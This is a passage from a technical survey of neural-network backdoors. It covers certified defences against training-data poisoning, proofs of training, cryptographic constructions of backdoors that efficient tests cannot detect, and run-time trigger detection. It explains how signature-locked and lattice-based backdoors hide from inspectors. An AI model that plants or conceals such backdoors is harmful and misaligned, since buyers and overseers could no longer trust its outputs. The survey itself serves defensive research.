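Pham and Sun reply that one can often widen the family of triggers. A proof that rules out triggers within a square also covers any oddly shaped trigger that fits inside it. If the attacker blends a pattern into the image at a known strength, the conditions stay linear and the method needs only a small change. If the backdoor affects only images of one class, the verifier can draw its samples from that class alone.

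Each extension takes more computation. Two 3 × 3 stamps have about 228,000 possible pairs of positions, compared with 676 positions for one stamp, and the number of unknown pixels rises from 9 to 18. The bounds also get looser as more pixels vary, so more checks end in "unknown".

Widening the family of allowed stamps eventually makes it false that the network has no trigger. If a stamp can cover the whole image, a picture of a 0 is a perfect trigger for label 0, so every good classifier has this "backdoor". A stamp that covers half the image may have room for a small but legible 0. The buyer has to set the maximum stamp size below this, and the accidental triggers in clean networks suggest that even 3 × 3 is too large for some small classifiers.

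Image files usually store 256 shades, while Pham and Sun allow every value in between. A proof for all real values also covers the 256 shades, but a trigger found among the real values may be useless to an attacker. Wurm constructs a network in which a pixel value of exactly 1/2 works as a trigger but 0 and 1 do not. He suggests that this may be one reason trigger searches that use continuous values sometimes report triggers in clean networks.

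The family could also include triggers that differ from image to image, as in the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect some of these. The verifier can then no longer rely on images sharing a trigger, and must show that most inputs are robust one by one. Local robustness certificates do this if the changes are small. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) accepts that certified robustness stops backdoors that behave like small universal perturbations, but objects that a certificate in one norm may not cover changes measured in another. It also points out that some small changes should alter the label, such as drawing a horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 1.

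Certified robustness gives no protection against semantic backdoors, which react to something in the scene itself, such as a particular person. The attacker changes no pixels, so there is no clean version of the image to compare with. Defining this family of triggers would require a formal description of every image that shows the person, which is at least as hard as building the classifier.

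## Certificates for training on poisoned data

A defender who runs the training can certify that a prediction would not change under any poisoning within a stated limit, without having to describe every possible trigger. With some methods, the limit applies only to the number of changed examples, so the certificate covers a white square, a tint or a semantic trigger alike.

### Partition and vote

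*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate classifier on each part and lets the classifiers vote. It assigns each image to a part by adding up the image's pixel values and taking the remainder after division by k, so the assignment depends only on the image itself. Adding or deleting a training image therefore changes only one part and at most one vote.

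Suppose 150 classifiers vote for the winning label and 60 for the runner-up. Each changed vote can narrow the lead by two, so the prediction stays the same after up to (150 − 60)/2 = 45 insertions or deletions of training images (44 if a tie would go to the runner-up). The proof assumes that an attacker can control a classifier's vote with one bad image, so it doesn't depend on how the classifiers work internally.

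Altering an image counts as one deletion and one insertion. Stamping a white square on a digit raises the sum of its pixel values, so the stamped image usually lands in a different part. Two votes can then change, which can reduce the lead by four. With a lead of 150 to 60, the prediction is therefore guaranteed against only about 22 altered images. Extending the guarantee to 500 altered images, one per cent of a training set of 50,000, would take a lead of 2,000 votes. With 2,000 classifiers, all of them would have to agree, and each would be trained on 25 images.

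If the attacker can change labels but not images, the defender can do much better. Levine and Feizi first learn image features from all the training images without their labels. They then need to split only the labels, and a changed label affects one vote instead of two.

The last column of the table below gives the largest number of changes for which at least half the test images are both classified correctly and certified. In the first five rows a change is an insertion or deletion, and in the last two it is a changed label.

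| Data and attack | Classifiers | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, any change | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, any change | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, any change | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, any change | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, any change | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| CIFAR-10, labels only | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
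| CIFAR-10, labels only | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

On digits, the vote is accurate even when a typical classifier is right only half the time, because the errors are spread over nine wrong labels. Photographs are much harder to learn from a few examples. The best guarantee for CIFAR-10 covers nine insertions or deletions, which is four altered images, and splitting the data further reduces both accuracy and robustness. The digit experiments poisoned at least 5% of the training data, which would be 2,500 images in CIFAR-10. The guarantees for label-only poisoning come much closer to the size of realistic attacks, but they do not apply to the white square, which also changes the images.

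Training takes little computation because each classifier sees few images. Training all 1,200 digit classifiers took about 6.6 hours on one graphics processor. However, the defender has to run all 1,200 for every prediction.

The theorem holds for any test input, including one with a trigger, and it applies whether we start from the clean or the poisoned training data. If the label predicted for an image with a trigger has a large enough lead in the vote, training on the clean data would have produced the same label. The trigger may still cause a misclassification without poisoning, as accidental triggers do in clean networks. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore counts voting as a defence against backdoors only on the assumption that the trigger fails without poisoned training data.

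### Variations on the vote

Bagging, an older technique, trains each classifier on a random sample of the data instead of a fixed part. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) derives a certificate for bagging, but the guarantee is probabilistic. Levine and Feizi report larger median certificates for their method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several classifiers, which gives stronger guarantees than using fixed parts.

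Certified defences against poisoning may have little room to improve. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if an accurate prediction requires at least n clean examples, a defence can tolerate only about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If this is true, voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The defender could then raise the limit only by learning from fewer examples, for instance by starting from pre-trained features, which the defender would have to trust.

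Two recent papers extend voting to text and to graphs, whose data points are linked. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) computes how many training examples an attacker would have to change to make a language model produce a particular harmful word or phrase. It also reports certificates for an AI agent's choice of tools when 0.5% of the data is poisoned. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) assigns each link in a graph to a part of the data according to the features of the two nodes it joins, so tampering with one link cannot move other links to a different part.

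### Smoothing over training sets

Randomized smoothing runs a function on many noisy copies of its input and returns the most common output. In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) treat training and prediction as one function, whose input is the training images, their labels and the test image. They add noise to all three, train a classifier on the noisy data and use it to label the noisy test image. They repeat this 10,000 times, although they can reuse the trained classifiers for other test images.

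Wang and colleagues tested this on pure black-and-white images of the digits 1 and 7, with 100 training images and a two-layer network. The noise flips each pixel and label with probability 0.1, or almost 8,000 flips per run. The method guarantees the correct label for 36% of test images if the attacker changes at most two entries in total across the training pixels, training labels and test pixels. This covers triggers at test time, but the white square exceeds the limit because it changes nine pixels in the test image alone. They conclude that existing smoothing methods have limited effectiveness against backdoors.

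Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add Gaussian noise to the training images and train up to 1,000 networks on different noisy copies. Let δ₁, …, δᵣ be the patterns the attacker added to r training images. If

√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < R,

where R is the usual smoothing radius, computed from the networks' votes, a test image carrying the trigger gets the same label as if nobody had added the patterns to the training images.

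The left side adds up over the whole training set, so the limit is strict. With 1,000 networks and σ = 0.5, R cannot exceed about 1.2, even if all the networks agree. Adding a 3 × 3 white square to just one training digit contributes an l2 size of 3, which is already over the limit. Weber and colleagues tested much fainter triggers, with an l2 size of 0.1. They used pre-trained networks and trained them further on a small part of the data (0.1% for MNIST and CIFAR-10).

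Certified accuracy was measured only on triggered test images that had fooled an ordinarily trained network. It was about 24% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it was between 9% and 16%, with 200 networks instead of 1,000. Clean accuracy hardly changed on MNIST and fell from about 60% to 57% on CIFAR-10.

The guarantee does not cover changed labels. It compares training with and without the added patterns, but uses the same labels in both cases, including any the attacker has changed. This is a large gap because most backdoor attacks change labels as well as images.

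### Bounds on every reachable weight

Voting and smoothing require the defender to train and run many classifiers. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, instead analyse the ordinary training of a single network. For each weight, they keep an interval that contains every value the attacker could give it. At each training step, they bound the gradient over these intervals and all permitted changes to the current batch, and update the intervals accordingly. After the last step, they check whether every network within the intervals gives the test input the same label.

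The intervals can grow quickly, as a model with a single weight w shows. Suppose w starts at 0, and each step moves it halfway towards the average m of the training labels:

w_new = w − 0.5(w − m).

All the true labels are 1, but the attacker can shift the average by up to 0.1 either way. After one step, w lies between 0.45 and 0.55. After two steps, its true range is 0.675 to 0.825, but interval arithmetic gives 0.625 to 0.875 because it treats the two copies of w in the formula as independent. After ten steps, the true range is about 0.2 wide, while the computed interval is 11.3 wide.

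The analysis typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but the guarantees are often useless unless the defender uses large batches and few passes over the data. The attacker's budget is also counted in poisoned examples per batch, not across the whole training set. On MNIST with changed labels, Sosnin and colleagues found no setting in which their method certified more than Levine and Feizi's vote, though the vote used 3,000 classifiers.

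In another test, they trained the final part of a network to recognise a new type of abnormality in retinal scans, with 3,000 images of it in each batch. If the attacker could mislabel about 600 of these, the guaranteed accuracy was no better than the network's accuracy before this training. The method can also allow for a trigger at test time. But even with no poisoning, a change of 0.009 per pixel brought the guaranteed accuracy on triggered images below 50%.

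*FullCert* (2024) also uses intervals and covers changes to both the training data and the test input. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) avoids much of the looseness by solving each training step exactly with a mixed-integer program, which gives the true range of 0.675 to 0.825 in the example. It relaxes the problem only between steps, when it replaces the set of reachable weights with a box.

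One test used points in the plane that form two interleaved half-circles. When the attacker could shift every coordinate by 0.01, MIBP-Cert certified 81.4% of test points, compared with 71.5% for *FullCert* and 69.0% for the method of Sosnin and colleagues. For shifts of 0.0001, all three certified about 84%. The extra precision requires solving two optimisation problems per weight at every step, and the experiments used only small data sets.

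*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* encodes the whole training run as one mixed-integer program, which removes the looseness that remained in earlier bounds. Its experiments cover only linear models. With 100 training points and a time limit of an hour, the solver found the exact worst case for up to five changed labels. On the same test problems, the earlier interval and step-by-step methods could not guarantee any accuracy above 0%.

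*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the interval approach to data that the defender must later delete, and to privacy guarantees.

### Infinitely wide networks

A ReLU network becomes easier to analyse as its layers get wider. In the limit of infinite width, a network trained with a suitable loss makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the prediction for a test input t is the sign of

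α₁y₁Q(t, x₁) + … + αₘyₘQ(t, xₘ),

where x₁, …, xₘ are the training inputs and y₁, …, yₘ their labels. Training sets each α to a number between 0 and some maximum. Q is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input would change the network's output on another. For ReLU networks it has an explicit formula.

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, use this to certify predictions against attackers who make small changes to training inputs but not to labels. They first compute how far such changes can move each value of Q. Two 0-or-1 variables per training example record whether its α is zero, at the maximum or in between. They then solve a mixed-integer program to find the combination that comes closest to flipping the prediction. To cover a trigger at test time,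 they also allow for changes to t when bounding Q(t, xᵢ).

The certificate is sound but not exact, because it lets the values of Q vary independently within their bounds. Gosch and colleagues compared it with actual attacks and found it tight for small changes but looser for large ones. They applied it to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Certified accuracy stayed above zero even when the attacker could slightly change every labelled paper.

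Those experiments used as few as 20 labelled examples. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the same program would need 100,000 of the 0-or-1 variables and about 2.5 billion variables in total.

If the attacker can change only labels, an exact certificate is possible at this scale. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, compute one in polynomial time for infinitely wide networks. The idea is simplest with a squared-error loss, where the output of such a network is a weighted sum of the training labels and the weights do not depend on the labels. If the output is 0.5y₁ + 0.3y₂ + 0.2y₃ + 0.1y₄ and all four labels are +1, the output is 1.1. Flipping y₁, which has the largest weight, lowers the output to 0.1, so no single flip can change the prediction, which is the output's sign. Flipping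 y₂ as well lowers the output to −0.5 and changes the prediction.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues then use these certificates to strengthen the guarantee for the vote. Suppose ten classifiers split six to four, and a tie would go to the current winner. The original certificate covers one flipped label, since it assumes any classifier might switch after a single flip. If each of the six needs at least 30 flips, the attacker needs 60 flips to change two votes, so the new certificate covers 59. On CIFAR-10, the median number of flips tolerated with ten classifiers was up to 26.5% higher than with 1,000 classifiers and the original certificate. Strong guarantees against flipped labels therefore do not always require splitting the data into tiny parts.

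Gosch and colleagues cite a bound on the difference between the outputs of a network of finite width h and those of the infinite-width network. With high probability, the difference shrinks roughly as ln h/√h, so the guarantee carries over only to networks that are wide enough. A defender can avoid this approximation by deploying the kernel classifier itself.

### When somebody else did the training

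A hospital that downloads finished weights cannot obtain any of these certificates, because they all depend on how the training used the data. Even counting the votes of 1,000 classifiers would give no guarantee, since the hospital can't tell which images each one was trained on, and the supplier could have used the same poisoned images for all of them.

The supplier could use a zero-knowledge proof of training to show that it ran the training as agreed. It first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the training data without revealing it. It then proves that the agreed algorithm, run on the committed data, produces the delivered weights. The buyer can check the proof without seeing the data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that most early work covered simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees, and that until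 very recently researchers considered such proofs impractical for large neural networks.

*zkDL* (2023) presents a system that generates a proof for each training step in under a second, for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters and batches of 64 images. Training for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 takes about 156,000 such steps, so the proofs would take just under two days at one second each. That is practical for a small image classifier, but the largest certified networks for CIFAR-10 have 256 million parameters or more. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists a newer system, VeriLoRA, for proving that a language model was fine-tuned correctly.

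Proofs of training would fit well with partition and vote, because the buyer could compute the voting certificate without help and the proof would show that each classifier was trained only on its own part of the data. But the certificate still assumes a limit on the number of poisoned examples, which is reasonable if an outsider slipped a few images into data that the supplier collected from the web. If the supplier is the attacker, it can poison every part, and a proof that it trained correctly on the committed data does not show that the data was clean.

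The proof also has to cover the random numbers that set the starting weights and data order, or it would miss the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues plant through them. The certificates based on reachable weights do not rule out these backdoors, because they take the starting weights and data order as given.

One remedy is to set the random seed by a fixed rule, so the supplier can't choose it. Levine and Feizi use the number of each part as the seed for its classifier, though they do so to make training reproducible, not to stop a dishonest trainer. Alternatively, the buyer and the supplier can each commit to a secret random number, then reveal both and combine them into a seed that neither could control. The supplier must commit to the training data before learning the seed, because otherwise it could choose data to suit the seed.

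## Cryptographic proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable

A buyer who cannot supervise the training can only examine the finished network. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors would escape any efficient examination, assuming that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any fast algorithm. The security of encrypted messages depends on the same kind of assumption.

### Indistinguishable networks

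In a hypothetical experiment, a referee tosses a coin to decide whether to train a network honestly or with the attacker's method, then uses a test to classify the network as honest or backdoored. The test's advantage is the rate at which it flags backdoored networks minus the rate at which it flags honest ones. A test that flags 60% of backdoored networks and 48% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.12, and random guessing has an advantage of 0.

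The two kinds of network are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time test has a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n as the problem size n grows. Some of the theorems below prove only that the advantage tends to zero, possibly slowly. Statistical indistinguishability also covers tests with unlimited computing time.

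A backdoor is undetectable relative to a training method if the attacker's networks are indistinguishable from networks trained honestly with that method. The backdoored networks must therefore be about as accurate as the honest ones, because otherwise someone could tell them apart by measuring accuracy.

Taken literally, this definition includes some trivial backdoors. Ordinary image classifiers have adversarial examples that anyone can find with a standard attack. A supplier could train such a network honestly and later use the attack to change the label of any input. No test could catch the supplier, because the network was trained honestly. An undetectable backdoor therefore matters only if it lets its holder do something that other people can't.

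### A backdoor locked by a signature

The black-box result of Goldwasser and colleagues applies to every training method. It uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature, even after seeing many signed messages.

The backdoored network combines the original classifier with a check that treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the network gives the label the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves like the original. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find a difference. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography also depends on them.

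The holder of this backdoor can make new triggered inputs, but seeing any number of them doesn't help an outsider do the same. The paper calls this property non-replicability. The white square lacks it, because one stamped image is enough to copy the trigger.

The trigger can also be very faint. An attacker could store a 512-bit signature and one bit for the desired label in the lowest bit of each of 513 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, changing no value by more than 1/255 and the whole image by at most 0.09 in l2 norm.

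The construction does not hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights, so they may well notice something odd in the network, but they still cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor. A complete verifier that always finished quickly could be used to forge signatures, which is another reason to doubt that one exists.

### Backdoors hidden in random weights

White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for two simple kinds of network. Both have one hidden layer with random weights that training never changes. The attacker tampers only with these weights.

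The first kind, random Fourier features, uses cosines instead of ReLUs. In an honest network, each hidden neuron's weights are a vector of independent standard normal numbers. In a backdoored network, these weight vectors come from a distribution that looks the same but has a regularity along the direction of a secret vector. Adding the secret vector to any input reverses the sign of nearly every cosine, and therefore the label.

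The proof that no efficient test can detect the regularity is a reduction. Suppose some efficient test could tell the two kinds of network apart. Given a batch of vectors from an unknown source, one could use them as the hidden-layer weights, train the output layer as usual and run the test to find out whether the vectors had the hidden regularity. Earlier work had shown that an efficient way to do this would also solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A typical problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two grid points. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers cannot do this quickly in high dimensions, and they base new encryption standards on that belief.

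For inputs with d coordinates and any fixed whole number c, the theorem gives a trigger that changes at most d^(1/c) coordinates and has an l2 size of 2d^(1/2c). These formulas describe what happens as d grows. For a digit image with 784 pixels between 0 and 1, the theorem does not provide both a small trigger and a hard lattice problem. With c = 1, the trigger has size 56, twice the largest possible distance between two images. With c = 2, its size is 10.6, but the proof then relies on a lattice problem in only 28 dimensions, which an ordinary computer can solve.

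The second kind of network does use ReLUs. It averages the outputs of its hidden neurons and gives the positive label if the average exceeds a threshold, the only parameter learned in training. The backdoor slightly increases the variance of the hidden weights along a secret direction with few nonzero coordinates. A trigger along this direction makes the inputs to the ReLUs vary more, which raises their average output. This turns a negative label into a positive one but cannot do the reverse.

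Detecting this backdoor means solving the sparse PCA problem. (PCA, principal component analysis, looks for the directions in which data varies most.) The problem is to decide whether a set of vectors comes from

N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ),

where v is an unknown vector of length 1 with few nonzero entries. The first distribution has variance 1 in every direction, and the second has variance 1 + θ along v. Anyone who knows v can measure the variance along it, but there are far too many sparse directions to try them all.

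The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from the planted clique problem. In this problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair of people in a network of n is acquainted, and a hidden group who all know one another may then be added. Researchers conjecture that no fast algorithm can reliably detect the group if it is much smaller than √n. The conjecture concerns randomly generated cases, so NP-completeness, which concerns worst cases, would not establish it. The resulting guarantee is also weaker than the one for signatures. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that a detector's advantage tends to zero but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

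### Do undetectable backdoors block robustness certificates?

Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a significant theoretical roadblock to certifying robustness. They imagine an ideal training method that produces networks with no adversarial examples. If this method has an undetectable backdoor, there are also backdoored networks in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can distinguish them from the robust networks. An efficient verifier therefore cannot certify the robust networks and reject the backdoored ones.

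For verifiers that only query the network, this argument applies to every training method, because the signature backdoor works with any of them. But α,β-CROWN and its competitors read the weights, and the conclusion for them is an inference from the definitions, not one of the paper's theorems.

Suppose a sound verifier certifies a random prediction of an honestly trained network at radius r with probability p, and a backdoor can flip every prediction with a trigger no larger than r. The verifier then never certifies a prediction of the backdoored network at that radius, because the certificate would be false. Calling a network honest whenever the verifier certifies the prediction therefore distinguishes honest networks from backdoored ones with advantage p. If the backdoor is undetectable, p must be negligible.

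If a training method has a white-box undetectable backdoor, efficient verifiers can almost never certify the honest networks at a radius that contains the trigger. Equivalently, if an efficient verifier can often certify the networks that a training method produces, the method has no undetectable backdoor of this kind within the certified radius.

The argument has several conditions:

- The verifier must be efficient. A fixed time limit is enough, with "unknown" counting as a refusal.
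- It must be sound even on networks that an attacker has designed, and its proof must cover the arithmetic of the deployed copy.
- The trigger must fit inside the certified ball, measured in the same norm.
- The honest networks must come from the training method that the buyer expects, and the buyer must have typical inputs to test.
- The backdoor must work on every input. If it works only on a share q, a sound verifier can still certify up to 1 − q of the predictions, so undetectability requires only that p + q be at most about 1.

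The AD-CERT network for CIFAR-10 has a certified accuracy of 65.1% at an l-infinity radius of 2/255. If a backdoored version could change the classification of every image within this radius, its certified accuracy would be zero, and a buyer would notice after checking a handful of images. The same is true of the faint signature backdoor, because the buyer's verifier reads the weights. However, the certified accuracy could stay the same if the backdoor worked only on the remaining 34.9% of images, or if it used a trigger larger than this radius, such as the white square.

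The two white-box constructions fit the argument, but only because their honest networks do not seem to be robust at the relevant radius. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 gives its holder no advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. A likely explanation is that moving the input by a distance of 1 typically shifts each cosine by about a full turn. Half a turn reverses a cosine, and the trigger is always at least 2 long, so changes much smaller than the trigger should flip the label.

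A similar calculation suggests that the honest ReLU networks are fragile too. Their inputs have length 1, so the average output of the hidden neurons is close to 1/√(2π), or 0.40. With 10,000 neurons, the averages for different inputs typically differ from 0.40 by only about 0.006, so a threshold that separates the inputs has to be very near 0.40. Making an input 5% longer raises its average by 0.02, which is enough to turn nearly any negative label positive. The trigger's length has to exceed 1/θ, where θ is a constant, so in a wide enough network anyone can turn a negative label positive with a change smaller than the trigger and no secret key.

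The roadblock would matter more for a network that is robust but whose robustness no verifier can prove. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with almost no certified accuracy may be examples. The argument does not rule out a white-box undetectable backdoor in such a network, but none of the constructions described here provides one.

### Distant inputs with nearly equal outputs

Bogdanov and colleagues construct a different kind of backdoor, which is statistically undetectable even with white-box access. Someone who holds the backdoor can take any input x and produce a clearly different input x′ for which the network's output is almost the same. The paper calls this pair an invariance-based adversarial example. These examples could be harmful in systems, like face recognition, that compare outputs to decide whether two images match.

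The network has to meet three constraints. The first layer must be a matrix of random normal numbers that maps n inputs to a smaller number of values, m, and training must leave it unchanged. The later layers can be trained and deep, but they must be bi-Lipschitz, which means they neither stretch nor shrink any distance too much. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

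The bi-Lipschitz constraint excludes the ordinary ReLU, which can reduce the distance between two inputs to zero. The theorem instead uses the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01. The result therefore applies to networks closely similar to ReLU networks.

If a first layer has one output and weights 3.1, 2.0 and 1.1, changing the inputs by (1, −1, −1) has no effect on the output, because 3.1 − 2.0 − 1.1 = 0. The secret is a combination of signs like this one. The attacker chooses it first and then draws random weights that suit it. Anybody can try all eight combinations for three inputs, but not the 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations for 784 inputs. The inputs have to be whole numbers. If fractions were allowed, an outsider could find a change with no effect by solving linear equations, because the layer has fewer outputs than inputs.

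Honest matrices also have such combinations, and the proof shows that their number varies little from one matrix to the next. Choosing the combination first therefore hardly alters the distribution of the weights. The total variation distance, which is the largest advantage any test can have, is

Õ(√(m/n)),

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. An honest network contains the same kind of colliding inputs, and the backdoor consists in knowing where they are.

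The paper measures the value of this knowledge by the backdoor strength. This is the smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest difference that the holder's pairs can have. Assuming that lattice problems are hard, the strength is at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the factor 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰, while √(m/n) is 0.1. Depth weakens the guarantee. With a leaky ReLU constant of 0.01, each further layer can divide the guaranteed strength by 100 or more.

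The distance is not negligible, and Bogdanov and colleagues give a simple test that comes close to the limit. Planting the backdoor makes the sum of the squared first-layer weights slightly too small. In their demonstration on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, n is 784 and m is 256. The expected sum is 200,704, and a nearly perfect collision lowers it by about 256, while the sum varies randomly by about 634. A test based on this sum would correctly guess whether a network has the backdoor about 58% of the time. The theorem's lower bound on the strength is below 1 at this size, so the demonstration is outside the range where the theorem is useful. The network worked reasonably well, and a simple classifier applied to its outputs reached about 89% accuracy.

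They also tested single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted combination produced outputs hundreds of millions of times smaller than the smallest that three other algorithms found. Collisions this precise would almost never occur in honest matrices of that size, so a test with unlimited time could detect them. It is not known whether an efficient test could.

A robustness certificate cannot help against this backdoor, because it does not cover distant inputs. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, for example, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, yet it gives the same output for (0, 0) and (0, 100). A small Lipschitz constant even helps the attacker, because it stops the later layers from magnifying the tiny difference that remains after the first layer. Ruling out such pairs would require a proof that distant inputs always have clearly different outputs. An ordinary classifier should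 not have this property, since it has to give the same label to many different images.

A developer could also use the backdoor honestly, by keeping the secret combination as proof of having trained the network. This would work because nobody else could feasibly produce a comparable combination.

### Pretrained image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 try to extend white-box undetectability to the networks people download. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) modify the fully connected layers at the end of a trained image classifier. Their proof again reduces sparse PCA to detection, and shows that the advantage of any efficient test tends to zero as the layers get wider.

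It is hard to define what an honest network looks like because nobody has a formula for the distribution of trained weights. Choudhary and colleagues therefore compare the backdoored network with a copy of the original that has random noise added to some of its weights. They argue that any reasonable detector must classify this noisy copy as clean, because it makes the same predictions as the original. This assumes that the original has a sufficient margin on nearly all ordinary inputs and that the noise is too weak to overcome it. In their tests, the copy agreed with the original on 97.2% to almost 100% of images, depending on the network and data set.

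Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy copy does not represent naturally occurring networks. The objection seems right if the buyer wants to know whether a network came from ordinary training. The theorem compares two networks that both contain added noise, so it does not rule out a test that detects the noise itself. Such a test would also flag harmless noisy networks, but a cautious buyer might accept that.

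The table gives clean accuracy before and after the attack, with the attack success rate in brackets. All figures are percentages, averaged over ten runs.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 80.2 → 74.1 (99.5) | 91.1 → 85.2 (75.5) | 88.7 → 80.8 (75.0) |
| ResNet-18 | 86.8 → 78.3 (93.5) | 94.3 → 85.2 (80.4) | 94.4 → 87.4 (60.8) |
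| Vision transformer | 97.5 → 97.3 (99.6) | 96.9 → 95.5 (95.5) | 98.0 → 97.6 (70.8) |

Three published detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12 against these networks, but a simple accuracy check would do far better on some of them. The noisy copies of ResNet-18 averaged 86.8% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the backdoored networks averaged 78.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3. If the results are roughly normally distributed, flagging every network below 85% would have an advantage of about 0.9. This check requires knowing how accurate the honest network should be, but the theorem covers even detectors that are given the original weights. The theorem describes very wide layers, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it shows that the guarantee does not yet hold at this size. The vision transformer on CIFAR-10 is a more convincing case for undetectability, because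 it lost only 0.2 points of accuracy.

The triggers change each pixel by up to 24/255, three times the largest l-infinity radius at which researchers usually report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Existing certificates therefore do not rule out these triggers.

Eggen and colleagues also work with a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, but they only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable. Their attack strengthens a direction that the network already uses internally to separate two classes. They report high success rates with a negligible loss of clean accuracy. They argue that detecting the backdoor amounts to deciding which of two unknown distributions the weights came from, and they conjecture that this is intractable in practice. This argument is much weaker than a reduction, because a successful detector would not solve any problem that researchers already believe to be hard. A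 detector might also succeed without knowing either distribution, for example by searching for a trigger.

### How close this comes to ordinary training

None of these theorems shows that an ordinary deep ReLU network, trained by gradient descent in every layer, can have a backdoor that is undetectable to someone who reads the weights. The signature backdoor works in any network but is hidden only from black-box tests. The white-box constructions of 2022 need a random hidden layer that training does not change, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such backdoors could survive further training. The statistical result covers deep networks, but it also requires a fixed first layer and excludes the plain ReLU.

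Another approach, by Kalavasis and colleagues in 2024, uses obfuscation, a cryptographic method for making a program unreadable while preserving what it computes. It covers a wider class of networks, as well as language models. But as Bogdanov and colleagues point out, networks without a backdoor must also contain obfuscated programs, and the method is far too inefficient for practical use. A buyer who expected an ordinary network would have good reason to reject one that contained an obfuscated program.

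These constructions differ from ordinary networks, and nobody has proved that backdoors in ordinary networks are undetectable. But no theorem guarantees that a defender can detect them either. Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a lecture at MIT, therefore recommends removing the backdoor without detecting it first.

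## Theorems on catching triggers at run time and removing backdoors unseen

A buyer who can't tell whether a network has a backdoor can check each input as it arrives, or compute answers in a way that the attacker can't influence. Both approaches have proofs that they work, but each proof holds only for restricted attackers or restricted tasks.

### A game with a random trigger

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu model run-time detection as a game. Both players know a class of functions that take n bits and output 0 or 1, such as all the functions that one network architecture can compute.

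1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x\* from this distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the class. It must differ from f at x\*, and on a random input it may differ from f with probability at most ε.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f\* with x\*. The defender can read the whole function and has to decide which of the two cases it is.

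A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

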